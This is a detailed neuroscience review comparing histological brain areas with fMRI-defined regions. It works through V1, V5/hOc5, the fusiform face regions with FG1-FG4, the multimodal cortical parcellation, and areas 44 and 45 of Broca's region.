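The table below assumes that the border near the response is straight and that its displacement is normally distributed around zero, with a mean absolute displacement equal to the distance Fischl and colleagues reported. The standard deviation is then 1.25 times that distance. For V1 it is 3.4 mm, so 5 mm is about 1.5 standard deviations, and 7 per cent of borders would be displaced inwards by more than 5 mm.

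The reported distances compare one person's border with another's. A map of the average border across many brains should estimate an individual's border more accurately. If individual borders vary independently around the average, the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2, and the last column uses this smaller value.

| Area | Reported distance | Wrong label, using one other brain's border | Wrong label, using an average border |
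| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 2.7 mm | 7% | 2% |
| Primary areas, on average | 3.7 mm | 14% | 6% |
| 44 and 45, left | 7 mm | 28% | 21% |
| 44 and 45, right | 9 mm | 33% | 27% |

With an average border, a response would have to lie about 4 mm inside V1 to keep the risk of a wrong label to 5 per cent. For area 44 or 45, it would have to lie 10 mm inside on the left and 13 mm on the right. The real risks could be higher, because the calculation ignores errors in locating the response, or lower, because imperfect reconstructions of the dead brains added to the distances that Fischl and colleagues measured.

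A researcher can report the probabilities at the site of the response instead of a single label. *Assignment of functional activations to probabilistic cytoarchitectonic areas revisited* (2007) proposes comparing these probabilities with the range of values on the area's map. A value of 40 per cent would be low for V1, where a large part of the map reaches 100 per cent. In an area whose position varies so much between brains that few points exceed 50 per cent, a point with the same value would be close to the centre of the map.

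### The stripe and the visual field map in V1

V1 has an unusually clear anatomical marker. A band of heavily insulated nerve fibres, the stria of Gennari, runs through its layer IV and stops at V1's edge. The stripe is visible to the naked eye in a cut brain.

An fMRI scan can also locate the border of V1 in a way that does not depend on how strongly the tissue responds. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in V1, so the area contains a map of the field. From the middle of V1 outwards, the preferred position moves from the horizontal midline of the field to the vertical midline, which it reaches at the border with the next area, V2. It then moves back towards the horizontal, because V2's map is a mirror image. Measured from the horizontal, the preferred angles might be 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 60° and 30°, which would put the border at 90°. This turning point stays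 in place when researchers raise the statistical threshold, whereas the edge of an ordinary patch of activity moves.

*Locating the functional and anatomical boundaries of human primary visual cortex* (Hinds, Polimeni and colleagues, 2009) used the reversal to find the border in ten living people. The volunteers watched rotating wedges and expanding or contracting rings, each repeating every 32 seconds. The timing of a voxel's response within the cycle showed which part of the visual field the voxel responded to most strongly. The team then used the 2008 probability map to predict the border from each person's folds, and compared this prediction with the reversal.

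They first checked the predictions against histology in 20 other hemispheres, where the predicted and actual borders were 2.5 mm apart on average. In the living volunteers, the predicted border and the reversal were also 2.5 mm apart on average, about the width of a voxel, so the gap was no larger than the known error of the prediction. This is good evidence that the visual field map reverses where the stripe ends, although nobody saw the stripe in these ten people. An earlier team had found parts of the stripe in living volunteers and reported a good match with the functional border, but because their slices were thick, their anatomical border was incomplete.

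The comparison covers only the central 10 degrees of the visual field. *Identification of the ventral occipital visual field maps in the human brain* explains that fMRI usually misses the outer edge of V1 because a display inside the scanner cannot fill the whole field of view. Some individual errors are also much larger than the average. In one left hemisphere, V1 measured 2,437 mm² by histology, but the area predicted from the folds was 3,515 mm², 44 per cent too large.

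### Motion responses and area hOc5

V5, also called MT+, has no such stripe. Physiologists first identified the area in monkeys, and scans later showed a similar response to movement in people. Malikovic, Amunts and colleagues (2007), in *Cytoarchitectonic Analysis of the Human Extrastriate Cortex in the Region of V5/MT+*, note that no classical map of the cells has a counterpart for it. Anatomists therefore searched the part of the cortex where scans had found the response, and identified an area they named hOc5. It has a broad layer III, dense cells in layers II and III, and sparse cells in layer V. Anatomists drew its border from the cells, but because scans had guided their search, the histology is less independent here than in V1.

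Wilms, Eickhoff and colleagues (2005), in *Human V5/MT+*, compared hOc5 with motion responses. Fourteen volunteers looked at a fixed cross while 500 white dots alternated between 18 seconds of staying still and 18 seconds of moving towards and away from it. The team marked the voxels in each person that responded more to moving dots than to still ones, then mapped the share of volunteers who responded at each location. They compared this functional probability map with the probability map of hOc5 from ten post-mortem brains.

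They counted a point as part of hOc5 if it belonged to the area in at least 40 per cent of the brains. This left 719 mm³ on the right and 622 mm³ on the left, each about the volume of a ball 11 mm across. The region that responded to motion in at least 40 per cent of the volunteers was about three times as large on the right, at 2,267 mm³, and two and a half times as large on the left, at 1,528 mm³. The next table shows how the overlap changed when they required more of the volunteers to respond.

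| Volunteers responding | Right: response inside hOc5 | Right: hOc5 covered | Left: response inside hOc5 | Left: hOc5 covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 40% | 28.6% | 84.9% | 18.1% | 41.5% |
| At least 50% | 45.3% | 63.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| At least 60% | 84.4% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 3.3% |

On the right, a stricter cut-off shrank the response towards hOc5, as expected if they share a centre. The location where most volunteers responded was 2 mm from the centre of hOc5. On the left, the equivalent location was 9 mm away, and a stricter cut-off did not bring a larger share of the response inside hOc5. Wilms and colleagues suggest that the left response was more confined, which could explain why it covered less of hOc5 but not why most of it lay outside. A separate group analysis, limited to within 15 mm of where earlier studies had placed V5, gave a better match on the left,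 with 39.5 per cent of the response inside hOc5 and 53.5 per cent of hOc5 covered.

Wilms and colleagues concluded that V5 and hOc5 correspond. Their data support this fairly well in the right hemisphere but only loosely in the left. Their processing probably accounts for some of the mismatch, since they used volume registration and blurred the scans with a filter 8 mm wide, nearly as wide as hOc5. The volunteers also differed considerably from one another, with the strongest response in each lying on average 9.5 mm from the group's mean position on the left and 8.7 mm on the right. The team therefore recommended using the hOc5 map to interpret group results, but a functional scan to find V5 in an individual.

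Later work found closer agreement when it located V5 by its maps of the visual field instead of its response to motion. *Human primary visual cortex shows larger population receptive fields* reports an average overlap with hOc5 of 74 per cent across 14 hemispheres, and at least 50 per cent in each. Some of the earlier mismatch may therefore come from the functional test. The region that responds to motion includes at least two areas, MT and MST, and different tests can disagree even within one person. In *Individual Differences in the Alignment of Structural and Functional Markers*, the region identified as MST sometimes extended beyond the motion-sensitive region that should contain it, and in four of 16 hemispheres it overlapped with the region identified as MT.

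### Better alignment of folds does not align function

If the folds determined where functional areas lie, matching the folds more closely should also align different people's responses more closely. Guo, Suliman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Motifs of brain cortical folding from birth to adulthood*, using scans of 1,110 young adults. The standard method aligns every brain to one average pattern of folds, but smooth stretching cannot remove some differences, such as a groove that is continuous in one person and broken into two in another. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted the hemispheres into groups with similar folds, with 30 patterns for each of three regions of the cortex, and aligned each hemisphere to its group's pattern.

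This made the average maps of the folds sharper, but it did not generally improve the overlap of functional responses. The team measured how concentrated the responses were after averaging across people, for tasks involving language, movement, social judgement and working memory. In the frontal and parieto-occipital regions, they became less concentrated for all four tasks. In the temporal lobe, they became more concentrated for working memory and less concentrated for the other three. The new method was also no better at aligning individual people's maps of cortical areas, which combined function with other features such as thickness and myelin.

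People with similar folds had slightly more similar response patterns, but the correlation was only 0.07 to 0.10, which corresponds to at most about 1 per cent of the variance.

These results are compatible with those of Fischl and colleagues, because the standard method already aligns the main folds. Guo and colleagues tested whether aligning the smaller, more variable folds helps further, and for these tasks it mostly didn't. They did not map the border of V1, and they accept that folds and function correspond more closely in primary areas. The finding matters most for areas such as 44 and 45, which had the most room for improvement. Matching the folds more exactly is unlikely to reduce an error of 7 or 9 mm in such an area by much, so researchers need some other information about the individual brain.

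### Seeing layers in a living brain

MRI can now provide some of that information by showing differences between layers in living people. Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, scanned four people at 10.5 tesla, more than three times the field strength of a common 3-tesla research scanner. Their functional voxels were 0.35 mm on a side and each contained fewer than about 2,000 neurons, compared with hundreds of thousands in an ordinary voxel.

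At this resolution, the stripe in V1 was visible in the functional images themselves. When the volunteers watched a flashing checkerboard, activity peaked at the depth of the stripe, in layer IV, where visual input arrives. The team also scanned one volunteer at 7 tesla with 0.8 mm voxels, and could see neither the stripe nor the peak in those images.

This comparison between structure and function needs no registration between people, because the landmark and the response appear in the same images of the same brain. It does need more precise alignment within that brain. In one example, an average error of 0.25 mm in the position of the layers from slice to slice hid the peak. Knudsen and colleagues used the stripe to identify a layer and did not trace the edge of V1. Most other areas have no landmark this clear.

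Without such a landmark, researchers would have to recognise an area by how its tissue changes with depth. Pizzuti, Bazin and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal laminar characterization of visual areas along the cortical hierarchy*, compared depth profiles of V1, V2, V3 and the motion area in one sectioned brain and one living person. In the sectioned brain, the average cell-density profiles of V1 and V2 correlated at 0.994 on the left and 0.999 on the right. Their border is among the sharpest in the cortex, so correlating average profiles is evidently a poor way to detect borders. A stain for one class of inhibitory neurons distinguished the areas better, with a correlation of about 0.94 between V1 and the motion area, but it works only on dead tissue.

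In the MRI profiles, one measure sensitive to iron and myelin changed nearly three times as steeply with depth in the dead brain as in the living one, a difference that Pizzuti and colleagues attribute to blood vessels. A profile from a living person therefore reflects the blood supply as well as the layers. The team also used atlases to place all four areas in both brains, so the study could not test whether the areas' borders were correct.

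Diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue, may come closer to what anatomists see in a stained section. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing cortical laminar architecture in the living human brain*, used it to estimate separate signals from cell bodies and nerve fibres in living people. The signal from cell bodies peaked about 55 per cent of the way through the cortex, while the signal from fibres increased towards the deeper layers. To locate a volunteer's borders with this method, researchers would first have to show that the way these signals vary with depth changes measurably at borders already established by histology. The edge of V1 would be the natural place to start, because the stripe and the reversal of the visual field map could both confirm the result in the same person.

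## Face-selective regions of the fusiform gyrus

The brain's face regions have no marker as clear as the stripe and the reversal of the visual field map that researchers can use to find V1. They lie on the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge on the underside of the brain, and researchers find them by comparing responses to different kinds of picture. Many people seem to have one face region towards the back of the ridge, called pFus-faces (posterior fusiform), and another near its middle, called mFus-faces (middle fusiform). Together they make up the fusiform face area, or FFA. Other patches nearby respond most to places, bodies or written words.

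A shallow groove, the mid-fusiform sulcus, runs lengthwise along the fusiform gyrus. Face regions lie on its outer side, and the main place region lies closer to the brain's midline.

### How a localiser picks out a face region

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, located face regions in 1,053 young adults using scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. The volunteers saw faces, places, tools or body parts in 25-second blocks of ten pictures. At every point on the cortex, the team compared the response to faces with the response to the other three categories.

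The choice of comparison affects which patches qualify. The invented figures below show the responses of two patches, in arbitrary units.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Bodies | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Places | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tools | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Faces minus the average of the rest | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Faces minus bodies | +1.0 | −0.3 |

Both patches respond more to faces than to the average of the other categories, but patch B responds most to bodies. A localiser that compares faces with that average could label B a face region, while one that compares faces with each category separately would not.

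Chen and colleagues then set a threshold, keeping the points where the difference exceeded Z = 1.65, which noise alone would exceed about 5 per cent of the time. They chose this lenient threshold because a strict one can make two touching patches look separate. One of them then drew the regions by hand, using the nearby grooves to identify each patch, and two colleagues checked the drawings.

Researchers define a face-selective region with one set of data and measure its response with another, because using the same data for both would inflate the estimate of its selectivity. Suppose that 1,000 voxels have no preference for faces and that their measured differences are pure noise. About 50 of them will exceed Z = 1.65, and those 50 will average about 2.1, because the threshold selects voxels whose values were raised by noise. In a second scan, the same voxels should average close to zero.

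Chen and colleagues also measured the response in a different task, in which 920 of the same people matched either faces or geometric shapes. The response to faces exceeded the response to shapes by more in the posterior region than in the middle one. This result cannot rule out a patch like B, because the task included no pictures of bodies alone.

### Four areas under the microscope

Anatomists have divided the same gyrus by its cell structure. *Cytoarchitectonical analysis and probabilistic mapping of two extrastriate areas* describes two areas at the back of the fusiform gyrus, FG1 and FG2, identified in ten post-mortem brains by observer-independent mapping. FG1, on the inner side, has small pyramidal cells arranged in visible columns and a thin layer IV. FG2, on the outer side, lacks these columns but has larger pyramidal cells in lower layer III and a broad, dense layer IV. The anatomists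 compared their maps with published scans and judged FG2 to be the probable site of the posterior face region. Anatomists later mapped two more areas further forward, FG3 on the inner side and FG4 on the outer side.

Weiner and colleagues (2017) tested how well histological areas match regions found with a localiser. They scanned 12 people and used the folds of the cortex to align the scans with histological areas from ten post-mortem brains. One team defined the functional regions and another defined the histological areas. Neither knew the other's results, so neither could adjust a border to make the two agree. This makes the test more independent than the one for V5, where the anatomists had used scans to decide where to look.

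About 81 per cent of the middle face region fell inside FG4, and about 75 per cent of the place region fell inside FG3. Chance would have produced an overlap of 20 to 25 per cent. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from registration, since nobody examined the cells of the 12 people who were scanned.

The histological area can be inferred from the functional region much more reliably than the reverse. Each functional region lay mostly in one histological area, but one area can contain several functional regions, and FG4 contains regions that respond to faces, bodies and written words. Suppose FG4 covers 1,000 mm² and the middle face region covers 300 mm². If 81 per cent of the face region lies in FG4, that part occupies 243 mm², or about a quarter of FG4. A researcher who has located the face region can therefore assign it to FG4 with fair confidence, but one who knows only that a point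 lies in FG4 would be wrong about three times in four to assign it to the face region.

Within FG4, the cell-body stain shows no borders between the face, body and word regions. These regions may still differ in ways the stain does not reveal, or their responses may change gradually from one to the next. Histology supports the claim that the face region belongs to a particular kind of cortex, but does not confirm that it is a separate unit within that cortex.

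The folds help to explain why the match holds from side to side. Anatomists had reported that the mid-fusiform sulcus marks the borders between FG1 and FG2 and between FG3 and FG4. *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture* (2025) reports a check of these borders in scans from 88 sessions with infants and adults. After the researchers aligned a histological atlas with each brain, the borders followed the sulcus in all but six cases. The software had placed the borders by matching folds, so this is weaker support than it looks. It shows that the alignment worked, but nobody observed a change in the cells at the sulcus in these scans.

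### Between one and seven clusters

Gao and colleagues (2022) questioned whether everyone has the same set of face regions in the first place. They showed 25 adults a rapid stream of photographs, six per second, mostly of objects, animals and scenes. Every nine seconds, a burst of seven faces appeared among them. The signal in a voxel that prefers faces should therefore rise and fall once every nine seconds, and the team measured how far this rhythm stood out from the background:

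Z = (A − μ) / σ

Here A is the strength of the voxel's signal at the frequency at which the faces appeared, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal's strength at 40 neighbouring frequencies. If A is 10, μ is 4 and σ is 1.5, then Z is 4, just above their threshold of 3.72. A voxel also had to pass a lower threshold in every run.

Many researchers blur their scans to reduce noise, which can merge neighbouring patches, but Gao and colleagues left theirs unblurred. They used software to group voxels that touched one another and counted any group of at least three as a cluster, rather than looking for a particular number of regions.

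People had between one and seven clusters on the underside of the right hemisphere, with an average of 3.4. In at least eight people, a single large cluster made up more than 80 per cent of the responding volume and ran from the fusiform gyrus into the neighbouring occipital cortex. Others had several small clusters scattered over the same area. Gao and colleagues could identify exactly one posterior and one middle face region in only one of the 25 right hemispheres.

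This variation doesn't come simply from applying one threshold to everybody. When the team took the most selective 1,000 mm³ of each person's right hemisphere instead, the number of clusters still varied. (The threshold needed to get that volume ranged from Z = 4.2 in one person to 19.5 in another, which shows how much the strength of the response differs between people.)

Gao and colleagues also argue that the number of clusters is unrelated to the total volume that responds, because the correlation of 0.34 was not statistically significant. This argument is weak because, with only 25 people, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.06 and 0.65. People with more responding cortex may well have more clusters.

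They then tested the histological borders, using a standard atlas of FG1 to FG4. Their index measured how often clusters crossed a border, from 0 if none did to 1 if all did. Lines at arbitrary positions across the fusiform gyrus scored around 0.5. In both hemispheres, clusters crossed the border between FG2 and FG4 more often than the arbitrary lines, even though that border should separate the posterior face region from the middle one. They crossed the lengthwise border between FG3 and FG4 less often than the arbitrary lines, especially on the left.

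The clusters also stayed on the outer side of the mid-fusiform sulcus very consistently across people. Gao and colleagues therefore agree with Weiner and colleagues about the side-to-side arrangement, but they disagree about the front-to-back arrangement and about whether there is a fixed number of face regions.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two teams' results conflict partly because they scored a match differently. Weiner and colleagues measured the share of a face region that lay inside an area, so a region with 81 per cent of its extent in FG4 and the rest in FG2 would count as good agreement. Gao and colleagues would have counted the same region as a cluster that crossed the border. They also repeated their test with a more tolerant rule, which no longer counted a cluster as crossing if more than 80 per cent of its voxels were on one side. Fewer clusters crossed under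 this rule, but clusters were still, if anything, more likely to cross the border between FG2 and FG4 than an arbitrary line further forward.

How a region is defined probably matters more. Chen and colleagues found two face regions in 95 per cent of hemispheres, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but they counted only zero, one or two regions per hemisphere, so a third could not appear in their results. A gap separated the two regions in 69 per cent of hemispheres, and the regions touched in 27 per cent. Where the response formed one continuous strip, Chen and colleagues used the grooves to divide it. The 95 per cent figure shows that experts who expect two regions can fit nearly every hemisphere to that pattern, but it is weaker evidence that someone without that expectation would also find two.

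Chen and colleagues have other evidence that the two regions differ. The posterior region was thinner on average and contained more myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and the two had different patterns of connections at rest. However, the most selective points of the two regions lay 2.3 cm apart on average, and over that distance thickness and myelin could differ even if they changed smoothly along the ridge. Chen and colleagues looked for a sharp boundary in these measures in individual hemispheres but found none.

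The gap between the regions is better evidence that they are separate. In people the project had scanned twice, the team located the gap using one session and measured its response in the other. The gap responded more strongly to bodies than to faces. If a body region usually lies between the two face regions, they are not just pieces of one patch split by the choice of threshold.

Gao and colleagues may have joined patches that Chen and colleagues kept apart. The gap measured by Chen and colleagues averaged 5.9 mm, about three of their 2 mm voxels but only two of the 3 mm voxels that Gao and colleagues used. A few responding voxels could bridge it, especially since Gao and colleagues counted voxels as connected even if they touched only at a corner. They also grouped voxels in the volume, which can join patches across a groove. They defend this choice by arguing that projecting a scan onto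 the cortical sheet can split one cluster into several. Blurring cannot explain the difference, since neither group blurred its data.

The comparison pictures might also matter. Gao and colleagues compared faces with a mixture of everything else, so the regions they found could include patches like B in the table above. To check, they tested four more people with a separate localiser for limbs. On average 27 per cent of the voxels overlapped, but removing the limb-selective voxels did not change the face clusters on the fusiform gyrus in any of the four. Responses to bodies therefore probably do not explain most of the variation, although four people are too few to be sure.

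Finally, both teams took their histological borders from other people's brains. Registration by folds misplaces even the edge of V1 slightly, and the border between FG2 and FG4 has no groove along it to guide the software. After Gao and colleagues matched the brains to a standard template, the position of the rear end of the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, still varied from front to back with a standard deviation of 7.5 mm. They accept that each person's true border might separate the clusters neatly. Their test shows that the atlas border is a poor guide to where one face region ends and another begins in a particular volunteer. It cannot show that the true border is irrelevant to face responses, because errors of this size would make a real border perform more like an arbitrary line.

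There is good evidence that face responses lie on the outer side of the gyrus, since teams with opposing views both find them there. It is less certain that the posterior region lies in FG2 and the middle region in FG4. This may well be true of regions that an expert has drawn by hand, but it is not true of all face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus.

### The multimodal map of the cortex

MRI can also provide borders without a microscope. In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) combined measurements from 210 young adults in the Human Connectome Project. They used cortical thickness, relative myelin content, responses in seven tasks, correlations between the activity of distant regions at rest, and the layout of visual maps. Software marked where each measurement changed steeply. Two neuroanatomists on the team then looked for places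 where changes in at least two independent measurements coincided, at roughly corresponding positions in both hemispheres.

The resulting map has 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. In a second group of 210 people, 96 per cent of the borders separated areas that differed strongly in at least two kinds of measurement. This is good evidence that the borders mark real differences in the average brain, but nobody sectioned these brains, so the borders were not checked against histology.

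To find the areas in individuals, Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learned the combination of measurements typical of each area. It detected 96.6 per cent of the areas in new people, but outlining an area is harder than detecting it. When they compared maps from two scans of the same person, the typical overlap score was 0.72, where 1 means identical outlines. If two outlines are the same size, a score of 0.72 means 28 per cent of each lies outside the other. Group maps from the two sets of 210 people scored 0.96.

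The classifier relied on task responses less than on any other kind of data, and without them it still detected 96.4 per cent of areas. Researchers who lack the time to run seven tasks can therefore still use it, but the outline of an area in a particular person may depend little on what that person's cortex responds to.

The map has a long area on the fusiform gyrus called the fusiform face complex, or FFC, which contains both face regions. Chen and colleagues explain that it is called a "complex" because Glasser and colleagues could not divide it further in group data, probably because averaging had blurred the differences between people.

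A localiser takes costly scanner time, so it would be useful if areas like FFC could replace it. In a conference poster, *What is the relationship between functionally localized brain regions and the Human Connectome Project …*, Rahabi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026) tested this for the fusiform face area, the parahippocampal place area, the extrastriate body area and the visual word form area. When they defined these regions with each person's own localiser, all four showed strong selectivity for the categories they are named after in separate data.

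The nearest areas on the multimodal map did much worse. Those closest to the place and body regions were far less selective. In those closest to the face and word regions, selectivity was reversed, with the supposedly preferred category producing the smaller response. Glasser, who helped create the map, also worked on the poster.

Rahabi and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only the tenth of each area with the steadiest signal at rest, and got the same pattern, so poor signal is an unlikely explanation. But this selection does not favour the points that respond to faces, so there may be a simpler explanation, that most of the area has other preferences. If 30 per cent of an area prefers faces by 1 unit and 70 per cent prefers other categories by 0.6 units, the average is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. The area then appears to prefer other categories to faces, even though it contains a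 strongly face-selective region. The body-preferring gap that Chen and colleagues found inside FFC makes this plausible.

The reversal is still surprising, because Rolls, Feng and Zhang (2024) found that faces activated FFC in 956 people from the Human Connectome Project. The two results need not conflict, since an area can, like patch B, respond more to faces than to the average of several categories but less to faces than to bodies. The poster's abstract does not specify which comparison produced the reversal, or whether the areas came from each person's own map or from the group average. A group-average outline would fit some people badly, which alone could weaken selectivity.

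The borders of the map could still be correct, because Glasser and colleagues did not treat every functional difference as a border between areas. In the strip of cortex that handles movement and touch, for example, they found five zones for different parts of the body and classed them as subareas. A face region could be part of FFC, just as Weiner and colleagues place the middle face region within FG4 alongside regions for bodies and words.

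A response in FFC or FG4 is therefore not enough to show that face-selective cortex was active. Chen and colleagues propose dividing FFC into its two face regions separately in each person, but they define those regions by that person's responses to faces, so the division still requires a localiser scan.

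## Broca's region: language responses and areas 44 and 45

Language responses in the frontal lobe fit the anatomical map less well than face responses on the fusiform gyrus do. Broca's region lies towards the back of the inferior frontal gyrus, the lowest of three long ridges on the outer surface of the frontal lobe. The surgeon Paul Broca linked this part of the left hemisphere to speech in 1861. Anatomists usually equate the region with Brodmann's areas 44 and 45. Area 44 lies behind area 45.

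Broca relied on brain damage, which turned out to be a poor guide to the region's limits. Broca's aphasia is slow, effortful speech that leaves out many small words. Amunts, Lenzen and colleagues (2010) point out in *Broca's Region* that a stroke confined to the region does not cause lasting trouble producing speech. Lasting aphasia follows damage that extends beyond the region. Researchers have therefore tried to define the region by its cells or by its activity.

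### Areas 44 and 45 under the microscope

Katrin Amunts and colleagues mapped areas 44 and 45 in ten post-mortem brains in 1999, using the observer-independent method. Area 44 was up to ten times as large in some people as in others, and the borders did not reliably follow the grooves of the cortex. The team noticed signs of further borders inside both areas but did not map them.

Nataliia Fedorchenko (2026), in *Development of an anatomo-functional model of Broca's region*, examined ten brains and divided areas 44 and 45 each into a posterior and an anterior part. The four new areas, from back to front, are 44p, 44a, 45p and 45a. They differ most visibly in layer IV, which is indistinct in area 44 because larger cells from the layers above and below mix with its small ones.

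| Area | Layer IV | Volume on the left (mm³) | Volume on the right (mm³) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44p | Fairly broad but sparse | 635–1,980 | 248–1,677 |
| 44a | Thin | 534–2,448 | 260–1,872 |
| 45p | Clear, moderately developed | 527–2,051 | 890–2,074 |
| 45a | Broad and densest | 369–1,881 | 816–2,247 |

The largest right 44a has about seven times the volume of the smallest. The area's position is also hard to predict from the folds. Area 44p began at the precentral sulcus, the groove behind Broca's region, in all 20 hemispheres, but the rear border of 44a varied. It lay at a shallow groove called the diagonal sulcus in seven hemispheres and at a branch of the large fissure below in four. In the other nine, no groove marked the border, so an ordinary MRI scan would give no landmark for it.

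Even the apparent difference in area 44's size between the left and right sides of the brain has become less certain. In 1999 Amunts and colleagues reported that area 44 was larger on the left in all ten brains. Fedorchenko's volumes for 44p and 44a add up to a larger area on the left in only seven of ten. The two studies may not have used exactly the same brains, and a small shift in the outer borders could also change the result.

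### How firm is the new division?

Fedorchenko accepted a border only if it appeared at similar positions in at least three neighbouring sections and with at least three block sizes. This is good evidence that areas 44 and 45 are not uniform, but weaker evidence that they divide into exactly these four parts. The smallest blocks contained only eight profiles, which is very few for estimating how ten features vary together.

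The written descriptions of the border between 44p and 44a also conflict. In one passage, Fedorchenko describes the transition from layer VI to the white matter as gradual in 44p and sharp in 44a. In another, the descriptions are reversed. The statistics don't depend on these descriptions, but an anatomist looking for the border by eye would not know which area should have the sharp transition.

The cell patterns also give some reason to question Brodmann's original border between areas 44 and 45. When Fedorchenko grouped the areas by the shape of their profiles, 44p was more similar to 45p than to 44a, and 44a was more similar to 45a than to 44p. Grouping by similarity alone would therefore put the two posterior areas in one group and the two anterior areas in another. Brodmann gave more weight to how distinct layer IV is.

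Amunts and colleagues measured six kinds of receptor in eight brains and arrived at yet another arrangement. They divided area 44 into an upper part, 44d, and a lower part, 44v, which were not clearly distinguishable by their cell bodies. They also divided area 45 into front and back parts, as Fedorchenko later did. The two studies' divisions of area 44 may partly agree, because 44v also lay further back than 44d, but the two pairs of areas are not interchangeable. Other anatomists and imaging teams have divided the region into two to five parts.

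Fedorchenko compared the new areas with the coordinates of peak responses in three fMRI studies of language and action. In the left hemisphere, responses to grammar and meaning fell mainly in 44p, 44a and 45a, while responses related to action fell in 44p and neighbouring areas. Some peaks that the original studies placed in area 44 fitted better in 6r1, a premotor area just behind it. All three studies came from one department in Leipzig, which Fedorchenko chose partly for its consistent theory and its close links with this kind of mapping. The comparison therefore can't show whether researchers with a different theory of language would find the same pattern.

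### A language region with demanding neighbours

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the region with Duncan and Kanwisher in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012). They scanned 40 people reading sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords. After each sentence or list, the volunteers judged whether a particular word or nonword had appeared in it.

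The team looked for voxels that responded more to sentences, which carry meaning and grammar, than to nonwords, which are harder to remember, and for voxels that showed the opposite pattern. They then tested both sets with other tasks, each in an easier and a harder version. Between 13 and 16 people did each task. The table gives some results as differences in percentage signal change.

| Comparison | Language voxels in 45 | Language voxels in 44 | Difficulty voxels in 45 | Difficulty voxels in 44 |
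| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences − nonwords | +0.35 | +0.32 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| Arithmetic, hard − easy | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.49 | +0.22 |
| Memory for locations, hard − easy | −0.33 | −0.15 | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Memory for digits, hard − easy | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| Stroop task, hard − easy | +0.08 | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.33 |

In the Stroop task, people must suppress an automatic response, typically reading a colour word instead of naming its ink colour. The voxels that preferred nonwords generally responded more when any task became harder. They belong to the multiple-demand network, regions that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. The language voxels in area 45 did not respond more to the harder version of any task. They belong to the language network, which also includes parts of the left temporal lobe.

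The separation is less clean in area 44. There, the language voxels' responses to harder digit memory and to the Stroop task were almost as strong as their preference for sentences over nonwords. Both tasks involve verbal material, so the responses might still reflect language. The team also smoothed the scans with a 4 mm filter, which could have mixed in signal from neighbouring multiple-demand voxels.

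Both kinds of voxel were present in at least 90 per cent of people, in a similar arrangement. The language voxels formed a cluster, with multiple-demand voxels in front, behind, above and below. Both sets crossed the boundary between areas 44 and 45. Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, conclude that researchers should stop asking what Broca's area as a whole does and make claims about its components instead.

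Despite this result, function could still follow the border between 44 and 45. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher took that border from a standard atlas, and a border carried over from another brain is typically off by 7 mm here on the left and 9 mm on the right. They left open whether their two sets of voxels match any division that anatomists can see. Areas 44a and 45p lie in the middle of the row of new areas, so the language island might occupy mainly those two. Researchers could test this by running the localiser in each volunteer and comparing the island with Fedorchenko's probability maps.

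### What a group average hides

Most early studies of language averaged scans across people after aligning their brains. This can create a mixed response that exists in nobody. Suppose that one coordinate falls among the language voxels of area 45 in six people and among its multiple-demand voxels in the other four. With the values from the table above, the group averages are

sentences − nonwords: (6 × 0.35 − 4 × 0.38) / 10 = +0.06

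hard − easy arithmetic: (−6 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.49) / 10 = +0.18

No one in the group has tissue at this spot that does both language and arithmetic, but a researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the spot helps with both, and perhaps that the two share a mechanism. The average preference for sentences is also about a sixth as large as in the six people who have it, so with moderate noise the researcher might miss it.

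Pooling coordinates from many published studies has the same weakness. The meta-analysis *Domain-general and domain-specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing* links the region both to a left-sided language network and to networks that serve other tasks. Fedorchenko searched a database of published responses and found that all four new areas are involved in general cognition. These results are equally consistent with a region in which every part is versatile and with a patchwork of specialised and versatile parts.

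### Should cells or responses define the unit?

Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher proposed that language researchers use a localiser to find the language regions in each volunteer, as vision researchers had done with the fusiform face area. The linguist Yosef Grodzinsky objected in *The Picture of the Linguistic Brain* (2010) that the fine anatomy of language areas differs in important ways from that of high-level visual areas, so localisers were unlikely to help much in language research. Grodzinsky preferred to interpret responses with probability maps from histology, which have the advantage that their borders don't depend on anyone's theory of language. Fedorenko and Kanwisher defended localisers in a 2011 reply.

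Grodzinsky's prediction has not held up well. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* describes 52 people who read sentences and nonwords under six sets of instructions, from simply reading to answering questions about meaning. Within each person, comparing sentences with nonwords picked out the same voxels under every set of instructions, though their locations differed between people. A method that picked out arbitrary tissue would not be this consistent. Histological maps can still help identify what kind of cortex the voxels occupy, which this consistency does not establish.

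A more general argument about localisers had begun in 2006, when Karl Friston and colleagues criticised them. They argued that a separate localiser scan is usually unnecessary, that a region may respond differently in the localiser than in the main experiment, and that averaging over the chosen region can hide differences inside it. They recommended factorial designs, which vary two things independently in the same experiment. Rebecca Saxe, Matthew Brett and Kanwisher replied that a localiser lets researchers state in advance which region they will test, accounts for differences in the region's location between people, and avoids thousands of statistical tests across the whole brain.

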